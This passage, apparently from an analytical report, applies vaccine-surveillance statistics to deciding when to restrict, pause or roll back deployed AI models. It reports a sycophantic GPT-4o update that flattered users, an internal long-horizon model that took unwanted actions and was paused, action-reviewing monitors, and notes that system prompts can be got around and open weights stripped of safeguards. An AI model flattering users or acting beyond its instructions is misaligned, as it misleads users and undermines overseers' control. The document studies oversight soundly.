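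A team can also use the harm from false alarms and delay to choose the average run length of a CUSUM. Going from one false alarm a year to one every ten years delays detection of a doubled failure rate by about 3 days. At 9 units of harm a day, that adds 26 units for each real change. But the stricter setting avoids 0.9 needless rollbacks a year, which saves 81 units if each rollback does 90 units of harm. The stricter setting is therefore better unless the failure rate doubles more than about three times a year.

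### Restrictions before rollbacks

A company usually has more than two options. Suppose it can switch off the feature where most of the serious failures occur, which removes 60% of the extra harm but also a fifth of the value the new model adds for users.

| Action | Certain loss per day | Extra harm per day if the model is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | $0 | $100,000 |
| Restrict it | $2,000 | $40,000 |
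| Roll it back | $10,000 | $0 |

In a one-shot decision, the restriction is better than doing nothing once p exceeds 0.033, and a rollback is better than the restriction once p exceeds 0.20. Having the restriction as an option therefore raises the threshold for a rollback from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowers the threshold for taking any action from 0.10 to 0.033. A restriction also leaves the model running, so the company keeps learning about it.

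Actions milder than a restriction should have even lower thresholds. Opening an investigation, for example, takes only staff time. Drug-safety researchers likewise generally prefer sensitivity to specificity when they are first generating signals, according to *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*.

Being able to reverse a rollback lowers $C_F$. If the company can investigate for 10 days and then restore a model that turns out to be fine, a needless rollback means going without the better model for 10 days instead of 90. In the calculation with waiting, this lowers the threshold from 0.86 to 0.41.

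But a step that the company can formally reverse may still have permanent effects. In May 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration issued a strict warning about rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, after studies linked it to heart problems. Chicago Booth's *A New Approach to Ensuring Drugs Are Safe* reports that use fell by 78% in 15 months and annual sales fell from $3 billion to $183 million. The agency removed its restrictions in 2013, after further studies, but sales never recovered. An analysis of more than 320,000 diabetes patients in the Veterans Health Administration later found no link between the drug and heart problems, though patients had not been assigned to the drug at random. If a restriction would make business customers switch permanently to a competitor, the company should set its threshold for the restriction close to its threshold for a rollback.

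Waiting can also make a rollback more expensive. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose effects become clear only after they begin, when undoing them is costly. If thousands of businesses build a chatbot into their products within a few months, rolling it back becomes costly too, so $C_F$ is probably lowest in the first weeks after launch, when the evidence is also weakest.

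### When one event is enough

In Keller and Rady's simplest case, a good machine never fails. A single failure therefore proves that the machine is bad, and the right response is to abandon it immediately and permanently. If good machines also fail occasionally, one failure multiplies the odds that the machine is bad by λ₁/λ₀, where λ₁ is the failure rate of a bad machine and λ₀ is that of a good one.

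Suppose a bad model would cause a catastrophic failure, such as shutting down part of a hospital's network, once a year, and an acceptable model would cause one every 1,000 years. If the company initially thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is bad in this way, one such event soon after launch raises that probability to 91%. If an acceptable model would cause one every 10 years, the same event raises it only to 9%. That is just below the threshold for costs of 1 to 9, but far above the one-shot threshold for costs of 1 to 99, which is the more realistic ratio for catastrophes. Waiting for at least 3 to 6 events, which suits vaccine monitoring, would be a mistake here.

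The company may even have to act before the first event. Take the case in which an acceptable model never causes a catastrophe, and suppose one catastrophe costs as much as 10,000 days without the new model. The one-shot threshold is 3.7%. Keller and Rady's formula for the cutoff with waiting is

$$p^* = \frac{(r+\lambda_1)\,s}{(r\,h+s)\,\lambda_1}$$

where r is the daily probability that a successor replaces the model. With 90 days left on average, it gives 4.5%. Waiting is worth almost nothing here, because the catastrophe itself is the only thing that would tell the company much.

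Regulators call acting without proof of harm the precautionary principle. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) conclude from an economic model in *Regulation and responsible innovation* that a regulator should be able to ban a product without such proof when the expected harm is very large, but not when it is moderate. Their model covers products that nobody can easily modify, such as asbestos. A company can often retrain or restrict a chatbot, which weakens the case for a ban.

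### Monitoring many kinds of failure

The chatbot example has so far used a single count of all serious failures. A real company would count many types separately, such as self-harm, fraud, privacy leaks and deleted files, perhaps in several languages. Suppose it monitors 200 types, of which 4 have a real excess, and each test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. On average, the company would detect 3.2 of the 4 real problems and get 9.8 false alarms from the other 196 types, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be real.

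*Active Postmarketing Drug Surveillance for Multiple Adverse Events* criticises existing drug surveillance methods for ignoring this problem. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends that evaluations of rare-event detectors report the share of alerts that are real and the workload they create, since the usual summary scores can look good even when false alerts overwhelm staff.

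Whether one real alarm in four is acceptable depends on the action. It is excellent for an investigation, and 25% is well above the 10% threshold even for switching off a single feature. It is unacceptable if any alarm leads to a rollback of the whole model. The chance of at least one false alarm among 200 independent tests is over 99.99%, so even a model with no real problems would almost certainly be rolled back.

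The crudest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 200 types, so that each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.025%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but a test that had 80% power would now have about 16%. The company would miss, on average, more than three of its four real problems.

*False discovery rate* control is less drastic because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the chance of having any false alarms. Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas published a version for e-values in 2022. With 200 types and a limit of 10%, a lone alarm needs an e-value of 2,000, but four simultaneous alarms need only 500 each. For a type with 10 expected failures, using the Bayes factor from earlier as the e-value, these thresholds correspond to 27 and 25 failures, compared with 20 when the company monitors only one type. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that the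 guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests, which is useful for a chatbot because one new jailbreak can produce several kinds of failure in the same week.

This version needs a complete list of failure types, but a company keeps discovering new ones. Online methods can handle hypotheses that keep arriving indefinitely, and *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) lists monitoring among their uses. Each new hypothesis gets its own allowance, α_t, and in the e-value framework of *SCORE* (2026) it triggers an alarm if its e-value reaches 1/α_t. In a simple scheme, the company splits the 10% into 200 equal parts and gives later tests a larger allowance after every alarm. The first type then needs an e-value of 2,000, and a type tested after four alarms needs 400. The drawback is that the outcome depends on the order of testing,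 so a serious failure type tested early faces a stricter threshold than a trivial one tested late.

A *hierarchical prior* instead uses all 200 types to estimate how much rate ratios usually vary, then pulls each type's estimate towards the average. If the rate ratios of the chatbot's failure types follow a Gamma(10, 10) distribution, a type with 6 failures against 2 expected gets an estimated rate ratio of 1.3 instead of 3. With 60 failures against 20 expected, the estimate is 2.3. The estimate from the smaller count moves much further because the evidence is weaker. Adjusting the estimates this way prevents many false alarms but can delay a true one, and it is least suitable for a new kind of failure unlike those used to fit the prior.

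Once the company has a realistic posterior probability for each type, it can apply that type's cost threshold without further correction. False discovery rate control doesn't account for costs, so it counts a false alarm about rude answers the same as one about self-harm.

### Fixed error rates or explicit costs

The main argument for fixed error rates is that they help outsiders trust the company. An outsider can simulate a stopping rule and check that its false-alarm rate is 5%. The company can't argue its way out of the rule when results are bad, and nobody has to put a price on a suicide. The argument against fixed rates is that the best error rate depends on the stakes. Gagne, Fireman and colleagues, in *Design Considerations in an Active Medical Product Safety Monitoring System*, write that the right way to limit false positives and false negatives depends on the product, the outcome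 and the potential link between them.

Gagne (2011), in *Measuring method performance in prospective safety monitoring*, shows how much the best rate can vary. He compared 93 alarm rules on simulated data about a muscle disorder caused by statins. He measured sensitivity as the share of patients' events that came after the alarm when the drug was harmful, so later alarms scored lower. He measured specificity as the share that came before any alarm when the drug was harmless. He then gave the two measures weights that summed to one and looked for the rule with the highest weighted total.

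| Weight on sensitivity | Best rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarm in a real data set of 14 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | MaxSPRT, α = 0.01 | 0.18 | 1.00 | None |
| 0.10 | Pocock-like alpha spending, α = 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.99 | Period 14 |
| 0.20 | Pocock-like alpha spending, α = 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.95 | Period 11 |

If 2% of failure types have a real excess and missing one is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the implied weight on sensitivity is about 0.16. In Gagne's simulations, that weight falls between those for rules with false-alarm rates of 10% and 40%, both much looser than the usual 5%. The exact rates wouldn't apply to a chatbot, but choosing 5% still implies a cost ratio, which the person choosing usually hasn't worked out.

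The main objection to explicit costs is that somebody has to choose them, and the people who might do so have different interests. In the model of Henry and colleagues, an unregulated firm earns the same whether its product is good or bad, so it never withdraws the product. Real companies face lawsuits and lost customers, but they probably don't bear the full harm. If the chatbot's company bears only a fifth of the harm from failures, its one-shot threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.50.

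A regulator can also err by investigating too much and banning too readily. Figueroa and colleagues find that it does both if it gives more weight to consumers than to profits. They propose to correct this with fines, limits on its investigation budget and limits on its power to ban without proof. But under the rules that make the regulator act efficiently, firms stop looking for harms themselves, because finding one brings them only fines. This would be a serious problem for a chatbot, since the company supplies most of the failure reports that any alarm depends on.

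Drug regulators have started to allow both approaches, at least for clinical trials. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 lets companies set their criteria for success by matching a conventional error rate, placing a threshold directly on the posterior probability, or weighing benefits against risks (Hogan Lovells, *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*). Ji (2026) stresses in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that companies must still justify these criteria and evaluate in advance how the design will perform.

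An AI company could do the same with its alarm. It would publish its costs and prior before launch, derive the threshold from them, and state the resulting error rate. For the chatbot, with a threshold of 0.86 and a 5% prior probability of a doubled failure rate, the alarm requires a likelihood ratio of about 120. By Wald's argument, an acceptable model has at most a 0.8% chance of ever setting it off, however often the company checks the data. An auditor can check that figure without agreeing that a serious failure costs $50,000. A regulator who disagrees with that cost can substitute another and see how many failures earlier the alarm would have gone off.

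## What vaccine safety alarms have led to

In vaccine monitoring, an alarm starts an investigation, and few investigations have led to a restriction or withdrawal. Some of the best-known pauses began with case reports from doctors, not with a sequential test.

### From alarm to action

When weekly monitoring at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) raises an alarm, staff first check whether something other than the vaccine caused it. According to Shimabukuro (2023), in *mRNA COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccine safety update*, they look for data errors and late records, repeat the analysis with other comparison groups, and plot the cases by day after vaccination to see whether they cluster. If one group of patients or one health plan accounts for most of the excess, they analyse it separately. They also read medical charts to confirm the diagnosis and the date of the first symptoms.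 Most monitoring teams read charts only after an alarm. Leite (2018), in *Near real-time vaccine safety surveillance using United Kingdom electronic health records*, reviewed 31 monitoring systems and found only two that routinely confirmed diagnoses before running the test.

An alarm that remains after these checks leads to a full study. *Vaccine safety signal detection and evaluation* (Su, 2025) describes the weekly analysis as fast but possibly biased. The later self-controlled study is less prone to bias but must wait until follow-up is complete. Officials also check whether other monitoring systems show the same excess (CDC, 2023).

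If the risk is real, officials can withdraw the vaccine, keep using it because the harm is mild, or change who receives it and when. Kulldorff's *Study Designs for the Safety Evaluation of Different Childhood Immunization Schedules* describes the last option as a middle course. This option works only if officials know how the risk varies with age, which they can't learn from the alarm alone.

### How many alarms were real

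The fullest record comes from the Vaccine Safety Datalink. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of weekly monitoring of five vaccines, with five to seven outcomes for each. Of the ten alarms, one led to a change in national vaccination policy and nine were false. Causes of the false alarms included imprecise background rates, changes over time in how often a disease occurred or how doctors coded it, unsuitable comparison groups, coding mistakes and chance.

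Chance probably explains only a minority of the nine false alarms. Five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each make 25 to 35 pairs, so tests with a 5% false-alarm rate should produce one or two false alarms. Even two tests on every pair, which the Datalink sometimes ran in its early years, would be expected to produce only about three. Most of the nine therefore probably came from problems that a stricter critical value would not have fixed. Yih and colleagues say that the Datalink has since corrected some of these problems and that others are unavoidable.

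Leite covered a longer period, from 2005 to 2015. Of the 31 systems, 23 were American. The Poisson MaxSPRT accounted for 44% of the analyses, the binomial version for 24% and the conditional version for 11%. Four studies used group sequential tests and three used control charts. A quarter of the analyses had no reported adjustment for differences between vaccinated people and the comparison group.

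These 31 systems reported 11 alarms in ten years, and later work confirmed three: seizures after the combined measles and varicella vaccine, seizures after the 2010–11 flu vaccine, and bowel obstruction after a newer rotavirus vaccine. The total is oddly low, since the Datalink alone had ten alarms in three years. Published studies probably leave out many false alarms, so the true share of alarms that were real may be below three in eleven.

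More recent studies don't settle the question. Of the 18 that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed, 12 reported no further evaluation with a stronger design.

Investigators can also dismiss an alarm too easily. Early monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix showed a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. That estimate was too high, but the Medicare study mentioned earlier still found that the vaccine nearly tripled the risk, and in 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added a warning to the label. Gandhi and colleagues cite Shingrix as an example of early bias because the fivefold risk did not last.

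The absence of an alarm has influenced decisions too. In 2005, doctors reported a cluster of Guillain-Barré cases after the new meningitis vaccine Menactra. Davis says the Datalink's weekly results, which showed no excess, helped vaccination continue. These results were weak evidence on their own. Lieu and colleagues expected only 0.18 cases if the vaccine added no risk, so a vaccine that raised the risk fivefold would still have had a 41% chance of producing none. Davis acknowledges that a definitive answer needed a much larger study.

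### Decisions that began with case reports

In the trials of RotaShield, intussusception occurred in five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 controls. The difference was not statistically significant, but officials checked the voluntary reports for this condition soon after launch.

By 7 July 1999, the reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimates that doctors had given 1.5 million doses by the start of June, and that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition by chance within a week of a dose. Only 11 of the reports were of cases within that week, fewer than expected by chance, so the MaxSPRT statistic is zero.

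CDC was still worried, because voluntary reporting misses many cases and the true number could have been much higher. The timing was also suspicious, since 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose. (Doctors are more likely to report an illness that follows soon after an injection, so the timing was weaker evidence than it seems.)

Officials then turned to more complete data from two places. At a large health plan in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but this figure came from a single case and its 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, three infants fell ill within a week of a dose, compared with about 0.5 expected at the background rate from New York hospitals. Those counts give a MaxSPRT statistic of about 2.8, just short of the 2.85 needed for a signal even with a short surveillance period.

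On 16 July, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, CDC recommended that doctors stop using the vaccine. It decided by something close to weighing harms and benefits, not by a formal test. The three sources gave consistent results, better data would arrive within months, and in most of the country the rotavirus season was four to six months off. A needless pause would therefore do little harm in July, but in January it would have left infants unprotected during an epidemic.

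The evidence became much stronger over the summer. By 15 October, the reporting system had 57 confirmed or presumptive cases that began within a week of vaccination, according to Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine*. Publicity probably brought in some of these reports, but further studies also found an increased risk. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that month, and on 22 October CDC's advisory committee withdrew its recommendation. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* adds that the decision might not suit countries where rotavirus does more harm.

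Case reports also led CDC and the FDA to recommend pausing the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine on 13 April 2021. Six women had developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with low platelet counts, after receiving it, and one had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, so the reported rate was below one case per million doses.

There were few cases, but the combination of clots and low platelets was extremely unusual, and European regulators had just linked it to the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses similar technology. The agencies also needed to warn doctors quickly, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this condition worse.

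Weekly monitoring could hardly have found the problem because the Datalink covered about 12.5 million people, under 4% of the US population. If its members had received a proportional share of the doses, they would have had about 0.2 of the six cases on average.

During the ten-day pause, the agencies searched for more cases, which brought the total to 15, all in women, after about 8 million doses. The rate was about 7 per million among women under 50. On 23 April the agencies lifted the pause and added a warning to the label. As cases accumulated, CDC recommended the other vaccines over this one in December 2021, and the FDA limited it in May 2022 to adults who could not or would not take another.

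The first evidence of myocarditis after the mRNA vaccines also came from doctors' reports. According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, the first reports came from Israel and the United States, and researchers then examined the risk in planned weekly and monthly analyses.

A more recent case is Ixchiq, a vaccine made from a weakened live virus that protects against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. In May 2025 the American agencies recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over, after reports of serious illness resembling the disease itself. The FDA lifted the pause in early August, then suspended the vaccine's licence on 22 August after further reports. European regulators had also restricted the vaccine for older people that spring, but they lifted the restriction in July and kept the vaccine on the market with warnings. Both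 sides based their decisions on case review, and they reached different conclusions from much the same reports about whether the benefits outweighed the risk.

### Decisions that began with a sequential test

The Datalink's clearest success involved a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). Researchers already knew that measles vaccination could cause fever and seizures. Weekly monitoring showed that 7 to 10 days after vaccination, children who received the combined injection had seizures at about twice the rate of children who received the varicella vaccine separately. Davis gives a rate ratio of 1.98, with a 95% interval from 1.43 to 2.73.

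*The Vaccine Safety Datalink* (McNeil, Gee and colleagues, 2014) reports that a study sponsored by the manufacturer used a different method and found almost the same result. The advisory committee dropped its preference for the combined vaccine. CDC later recommended separate injections for the first dose at 12 to 47 months, unless the parents preferred the combined vaccine.

A formal test therefore started the process, and a second study confirmed the result before the advice changed. The decision was also unusually easy because the older vaccines were still available and protected against the same diseases, and switching back meant one extra injection for each child.

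The stroke alarm of 2023 was harder to interpret. The Datalink was monitoring the bivalent COVID-19 boosters, which targeted two strains of the virus. For each day, it compared strokes among people in the first three weeks after their injection with strokes among similar people in weeks four to six. For people aged 65 and over who had received the Pfizer booster, the p-value fell below 1%, the threshold for an alarm. When CDC and the FDA announced this on 13 January 2023, the Datalink had recorded 130 strokes within three weeks of vaccination among about 550,000 recipients, according to Advisory Board (2023). The agencies continued to recommend the booster while they investigated.

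The table brings together the later comparisons for people aged 65 and over, from Shimabukuro and Su. Intervals are 95% unless marked.

| Comparison | Rate ratio for stroke | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–3 against weeks 4–6, highest reported value | 1.92 | – |
| The same comparison by April 2023 | 1.26 | 0.99–1.60 |
| Boosted people against eligible people without the booster | 1.01 | 0.86–1.19 |
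| Self-controlled study, booster alone | 0.85 | 0.53–1.37 |
| Self-controlled study, booster and flu vaccine on the same day | 1.25 | 0.94–1.68 |
| Medicare records, the next year's Pfizer vaccine | 1.03 | 0.91–1.17 (99%) |

Part of the explanation seems to be that strokes were rarer than expected in the comparison period, weeks four to six, which raised the ratio even if the first three weeks were normal. Chance may also have contributed, because the Datalink was tracking 23 outcomes for two vaccines in at least two age groups, or more than 90 series. If each series had only a 1% chance of a false alarm, about one false alarm would be expected.

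CDC also cited the lack of an unusual pattern in voluntary reports, but this was poor evidence of safety. Even counting cases still under review, the reporting system had received 60 reports of strokes or brief stroke-like attacks within three weeks of the Pfizer booster in this age group. About 5,000 would have occurred by chance, so the system was receiving only about 1% of cases and couldn't have detected a 26% increase.

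Similar alarms went off for the 2023–24 vaccines, for Moderna recipients aged 65 and over and Pfizer recipients aged 50 to 64. Self-controlled studies again found no statistically significant increase, and neither did an FDA study of 7.6 million vaccinated Medicare patients. The Medicare result makes a large effect very unlikely for that year's vaccine. The evidence on the 2022–23 booster is less precise, and a moderate increase after same-day flu vaccination remains possible. A formal test prompted the announcement, but the agencies found no reason to restrict the vaccine when they investigated.

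### Confirming an alarm with a second test

In the stroke investigation, analysts followed a fast method with a more careful one. Arshad, Lai and colleagues, in *Best of intent, worst of both worlds*, tested whether this approach could catch most real problems and then discard the false ones, using four American databases and six vaccine exposures. They first applied a historical comparison, which is sensitive but produces many false alarms, and then a self-controlled design, which produces few false alarms but misses more real effects. They used negative controls and artificial positive controls to measure both kinds of error.

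The combination gave few false alarms, but it missed many real effects. Arshad and colleagues conclude that it was no improvement on using either method alone. The results varied between vaccines, and the positive controls were artificial, but the combination can never detect more real effects than the less sensitive method alone, because it only flags effects that both methods detect.

Suppose the chatbot's first test flags 95% of bad models and 30% of acceptable ones, and the second flags 60% of bad models and 5% of acceptable ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both tests to flag a model lowers the false-alarm rate to 1.5% but detects only 57% of bad models. The company would keep or restore another 38% of bad models because the second test failed to confirm the first test's correct alarm.

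Confirmation is still useful because a second test can expose a bad comparison group, as it probably did with the strokes. But a negative result is only weak evidence against harm if the second test had little chance of detecting a real problem. The company should calculate that chance before it runs the test, and use more data if the chance is too low. It can also combine the evidence from both tests into one posterior probability of harm, which a weak negative result would lower only slightly.

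### What pauses cost

Critics argue that pausing a vaccine frightens people away from good products as well as the suspect one. McNeil and colleagues warn more generally that widespread concern about side effects can reduce vaccination and allow diseases to return.

The Johnson & Johnson pause damaged confidence in that vaccine. An Economist/YouGov poll was under way when the agencies announced the pause. Of the Americans interviewed before the news, 52% considered the vaccine safe, compared with 37% of those interviewed after it. Opinions of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines hardly changed.

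The effect on vaccination as a whole is much less certain. US vaccinations peaked at about 3.4 million doses a day in the week of the pause and fell to about 2 million by mid-May. But the paused vaccine made up less than 4% of the doses given by then. Nearly half of adults had already received a first dose, and some areas were running out of willing people before the pause. The whole country heard the news on the same day, so there is no unaffected group to compare with. The pause may have contributed to the fall, but the timing alone can't show by how much.

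Hiding an alarm also has risks, and experiments suggest it would be a poor way to protect confidence. In a study that Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues published in 2021, Danes and Americans read different descriptions of a new COVID-19 vaccine. Frank statements about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make them more willing, and it reduced trust. The experiments tested messages about a hypothetical vaccine, so they are only indirect evidence about real pauses.

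The main harm from RotaShield's withdrawal was probably that the United States had no rotavirus vaccine until a replacement arrived in 2006. CDC estimated that rotavirus caused 20 to 40 deaths and more than 50,000 hospital admissions in the country each year. Over a little more than six years, that is roughly 130 to 250 deaths and over 300,000 admissions, many of which a vaccine could have prevented. The withdrawal didn't make parents refuse later rotavirus vaccines, which most American infants now receive.

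By comparison, the Minnesota rate implies about 5 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 doses. Each year, giving three doses to all 4 million newborns would therefore cause roughly 550 extra cases. The rate comes from only three infants, so the true number could be several times higher or lower, but it would still be far below 50,000. Judged by hospital admissions alone, RotaShield was probably better than no vaccine even in the United States. The decision makes sense only if the committee gave much more weight to harm caused by a vaccine than to harm caused by the lack of one.

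## Restricting and rolling back AI models

When the United States withdrew RotaShield, it had no other rotavirus vaccine to offer. An AI company usually still has the model it just replaced, and it can take several milder steps before restoring that model.

### The available actions

The mildest step is to change the *system prompt*, the instructions that the company puts before every conversation. This requires no retraining and reaches all users of the company's own app at once, though it may not reach business customers who write their own prompts. A system prompt influences the model's behavior but does not guarantee it, and a determined user can often get around the instructions.

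Blocking a feature, such as web access or the ability to run code, is more dependable because ordinary software enforces the block. The company needs a switch for each feature, and failure reports that record which feature was in use so it knows which one to turn off.

A third option is to limit who can use the model, for example to adults, to paying customers or to a small random share of traffic. This requires user accounts, and sometimes proof of age or identity.

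A pause makes the model unavailable to everyone. While it lasts, it is worse for users than a rollback, because nothing replaces the model. But the company can impose a pause within minutes and end it as soon as it knows more.

A rollback requires a stored copy of the old model, enough hardware to run it, and prompts and tools that still work with it. OpenAI took around 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). For the chatbot in the running example, a day's delay means 2 extra serious failures if the failure rate has doubled, and 18 if it has risen tenfold. After a tenfold rise, the company should pause the model or block features while it prepares the rollback.

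Rolling back an AI agent restores its configuration but can't reverse its actions in the outside world, such as sending an email or deleting a file (Lonkar, 2026, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*). Delaying a rollback is therefore more harmful with agents than with a chatbot that only writes text.

All of these actions depend on the company running the model itself. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, is particularly well placed to take them. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall notice that Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, the company owned all 3,871 affected vehicles and updated their software within two weeks.

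A developer that publishes its model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives up this control. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. If a serious fault appears later, the developer can take down the files, ask hosting sites to do the same and publish a corrected version, but existing copies keep working. The value of waiting, which raised the rollback threshold in the running example from 0.10 to 0.86, disappears once the weights are published. A company that plans to publish them can preserve that value for a while by first offering the model only through its own servers and monitoring its use there.

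### What decided the known cases

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff then monitored early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the system prompt late that night and began the full rollback on Monday.

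Before launch, most of OpenAI's offline evaluations raised no concern, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision.

People often like a model that agrees with them, so the fault improved the measure that was supposed to detect it. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, and a MaxSPRT on thumbs-down ratings would have failed for the same reason. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block launches on qualitative evidence even when the A/B results look good.

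The second case involved a model that only OpenAI staff could use. It could work for very long periods without supervision, and it took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access because of these incidents and later restored part of it. OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has checked it.

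Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. On 20 July 2026, several weeks after the model's return, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The replay was a sensible test of known problems, but it couldn't show how often the model would misbehave in new ways. Even the known problems were hard to reproduce exactly, because the model can act differently in the same situation.

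Waymo has paused its freeway service more than once. On 11 April 2026 one of its vehicles drove past closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did so. The company restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations. On 18 May seven vehicles entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It decided on a recall on 8 June, began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June.

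On 5 November, three Waymo vehicles drove into another construction zone. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a video of the incident spread widely. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept its service on city streets. The company said the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles by the end of the month.

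The Poisson formula fits these construction-zone failures badly because the 16 vehicles involved failed on only four days. The vehicles run similar software, so if one mishandles a road layout, the next to arrive probably will too. Counting each episode once gives 4 events instead of 16, which describes the evidence about the rate more fairly but makes it much weaker. The possible harm also mattered more to the decision than the count. A car driving at speed among road workers could kill several people, and a freeway ban still leaves passengers with a taxi service.

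In June, Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo should have started a full investigation after the first event on 11 April. He added that the company had made the same mistake with flooded roads and stopped school buses, resuming service after a quick fix and then having further incidents. The November incidents support his argument. They also show that a period without reported failures is weak evidence that a repair has worked. More than four months passed between the return to freeways and the 5 November incident, so even a rule requiring 100 days without a reported construction-zone failure would not have kept the cars off the freeway.

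No AI developer appears to have published a failure count, rate or probability at which it would restrict or roll back a released model. The accounts from OpenAI and Waymo describe people judging what to do after particular events. Developers' safety frameworks do contain thresholds, but these mostly concern a model's capabilities and the protection it needs before release. OpenAI also acted before release in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

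### Tests of automatic rules

Researchers have tested automatic rules for restricting and rolling back simpler AI systems. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift2Act, a controller for image classifiers whose inputs change over time. Drift2Act estimates the type of change, obtains the correct labels for a few randomly chosen recent images, and uses a confidence sequence to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate.

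If the upper limit is 20% or lower, the controller chooses among low-cost actions, such as recalibrating the model's confidence. If it is above 20%, the controller no longer treats the model as reliable, sends selected images to a fallback such as human review, and schedules a rollback or retraining. The study sets the cost at 0.3 units for using the fallback, 1.5 for a rollback and 12 for retraining.

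The table gives the number of safety violations, followed by the total cost. The first data set contains tissue slides from several hospitals, the second contains pictures in different styles, and the third contains photographs with artificial changes.

| Method | Tissue slides | Picture styles | Artificial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms but take no action | 46 / 3.2 | 63 / 4.1 | 52 / 2.6 |
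| Retrain on a fixed schedule | 9 / 41.5 | 14 / 45.0 | 10 / 36.0 |
| Adapt the model continuously | 3 / 58.0 | 6 / 64.0 | 4 / 52.0 |
| Drift2Act without the error limit | 7 / 18.7 | 11 / 22.5 | 8 / 16.8 |
| Drift2Act | 0 / 24.6 | 1 / 29.8 | 0 / 21.2 |

Adding the error limit nearly eliminated violations and raised costs by 26% to 32%. It also shortened recovery, from 98 steps to 62 on the tissue slides.

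Drift2Act restricts a model unless the data show that it is good enough, whereas MaxSPRT leaves a model alone until the data show that it is bad. Showing that a model is good enough is easy when the limit on its error rate is 20%. In a single check, 14 randomly chosen images without an error are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. To show with the same confidence that the chatbot's rate of serious failures is below 4 per million, the company would need about 750,000 randomly chosen conversations without a serious failure, and it would have to label all of them correctly. An acceptable model has only a 22% chance of having no serious failures in that many conversations.

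*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, from November 2026, reported less favourable results for a rule with a rollback stage. Its controller retrains a model only after a detector has flagged a change, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If one of these conditions is not met, it alerts a person instead. Each retrained model first gets 20% of traffic, then all of it for a trial period, and the controller rolls the model back if it does clearly worse than the old one.

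The study compared this controller with six other policies on 13 data streams, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensors. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus a penalty for every action. The controller did not win in every case, contrary to the study's hypothesis. When the penalty for retraining was no more than one wrong prediction, frequent retraining did best, and no policy's average rank differed significantly from the controller's. The controller beat three simple policies at once on only four streams, and only when the penalty for one retraining reached a minimum that ranged from 41 to 237 wrong predictions across those streams.

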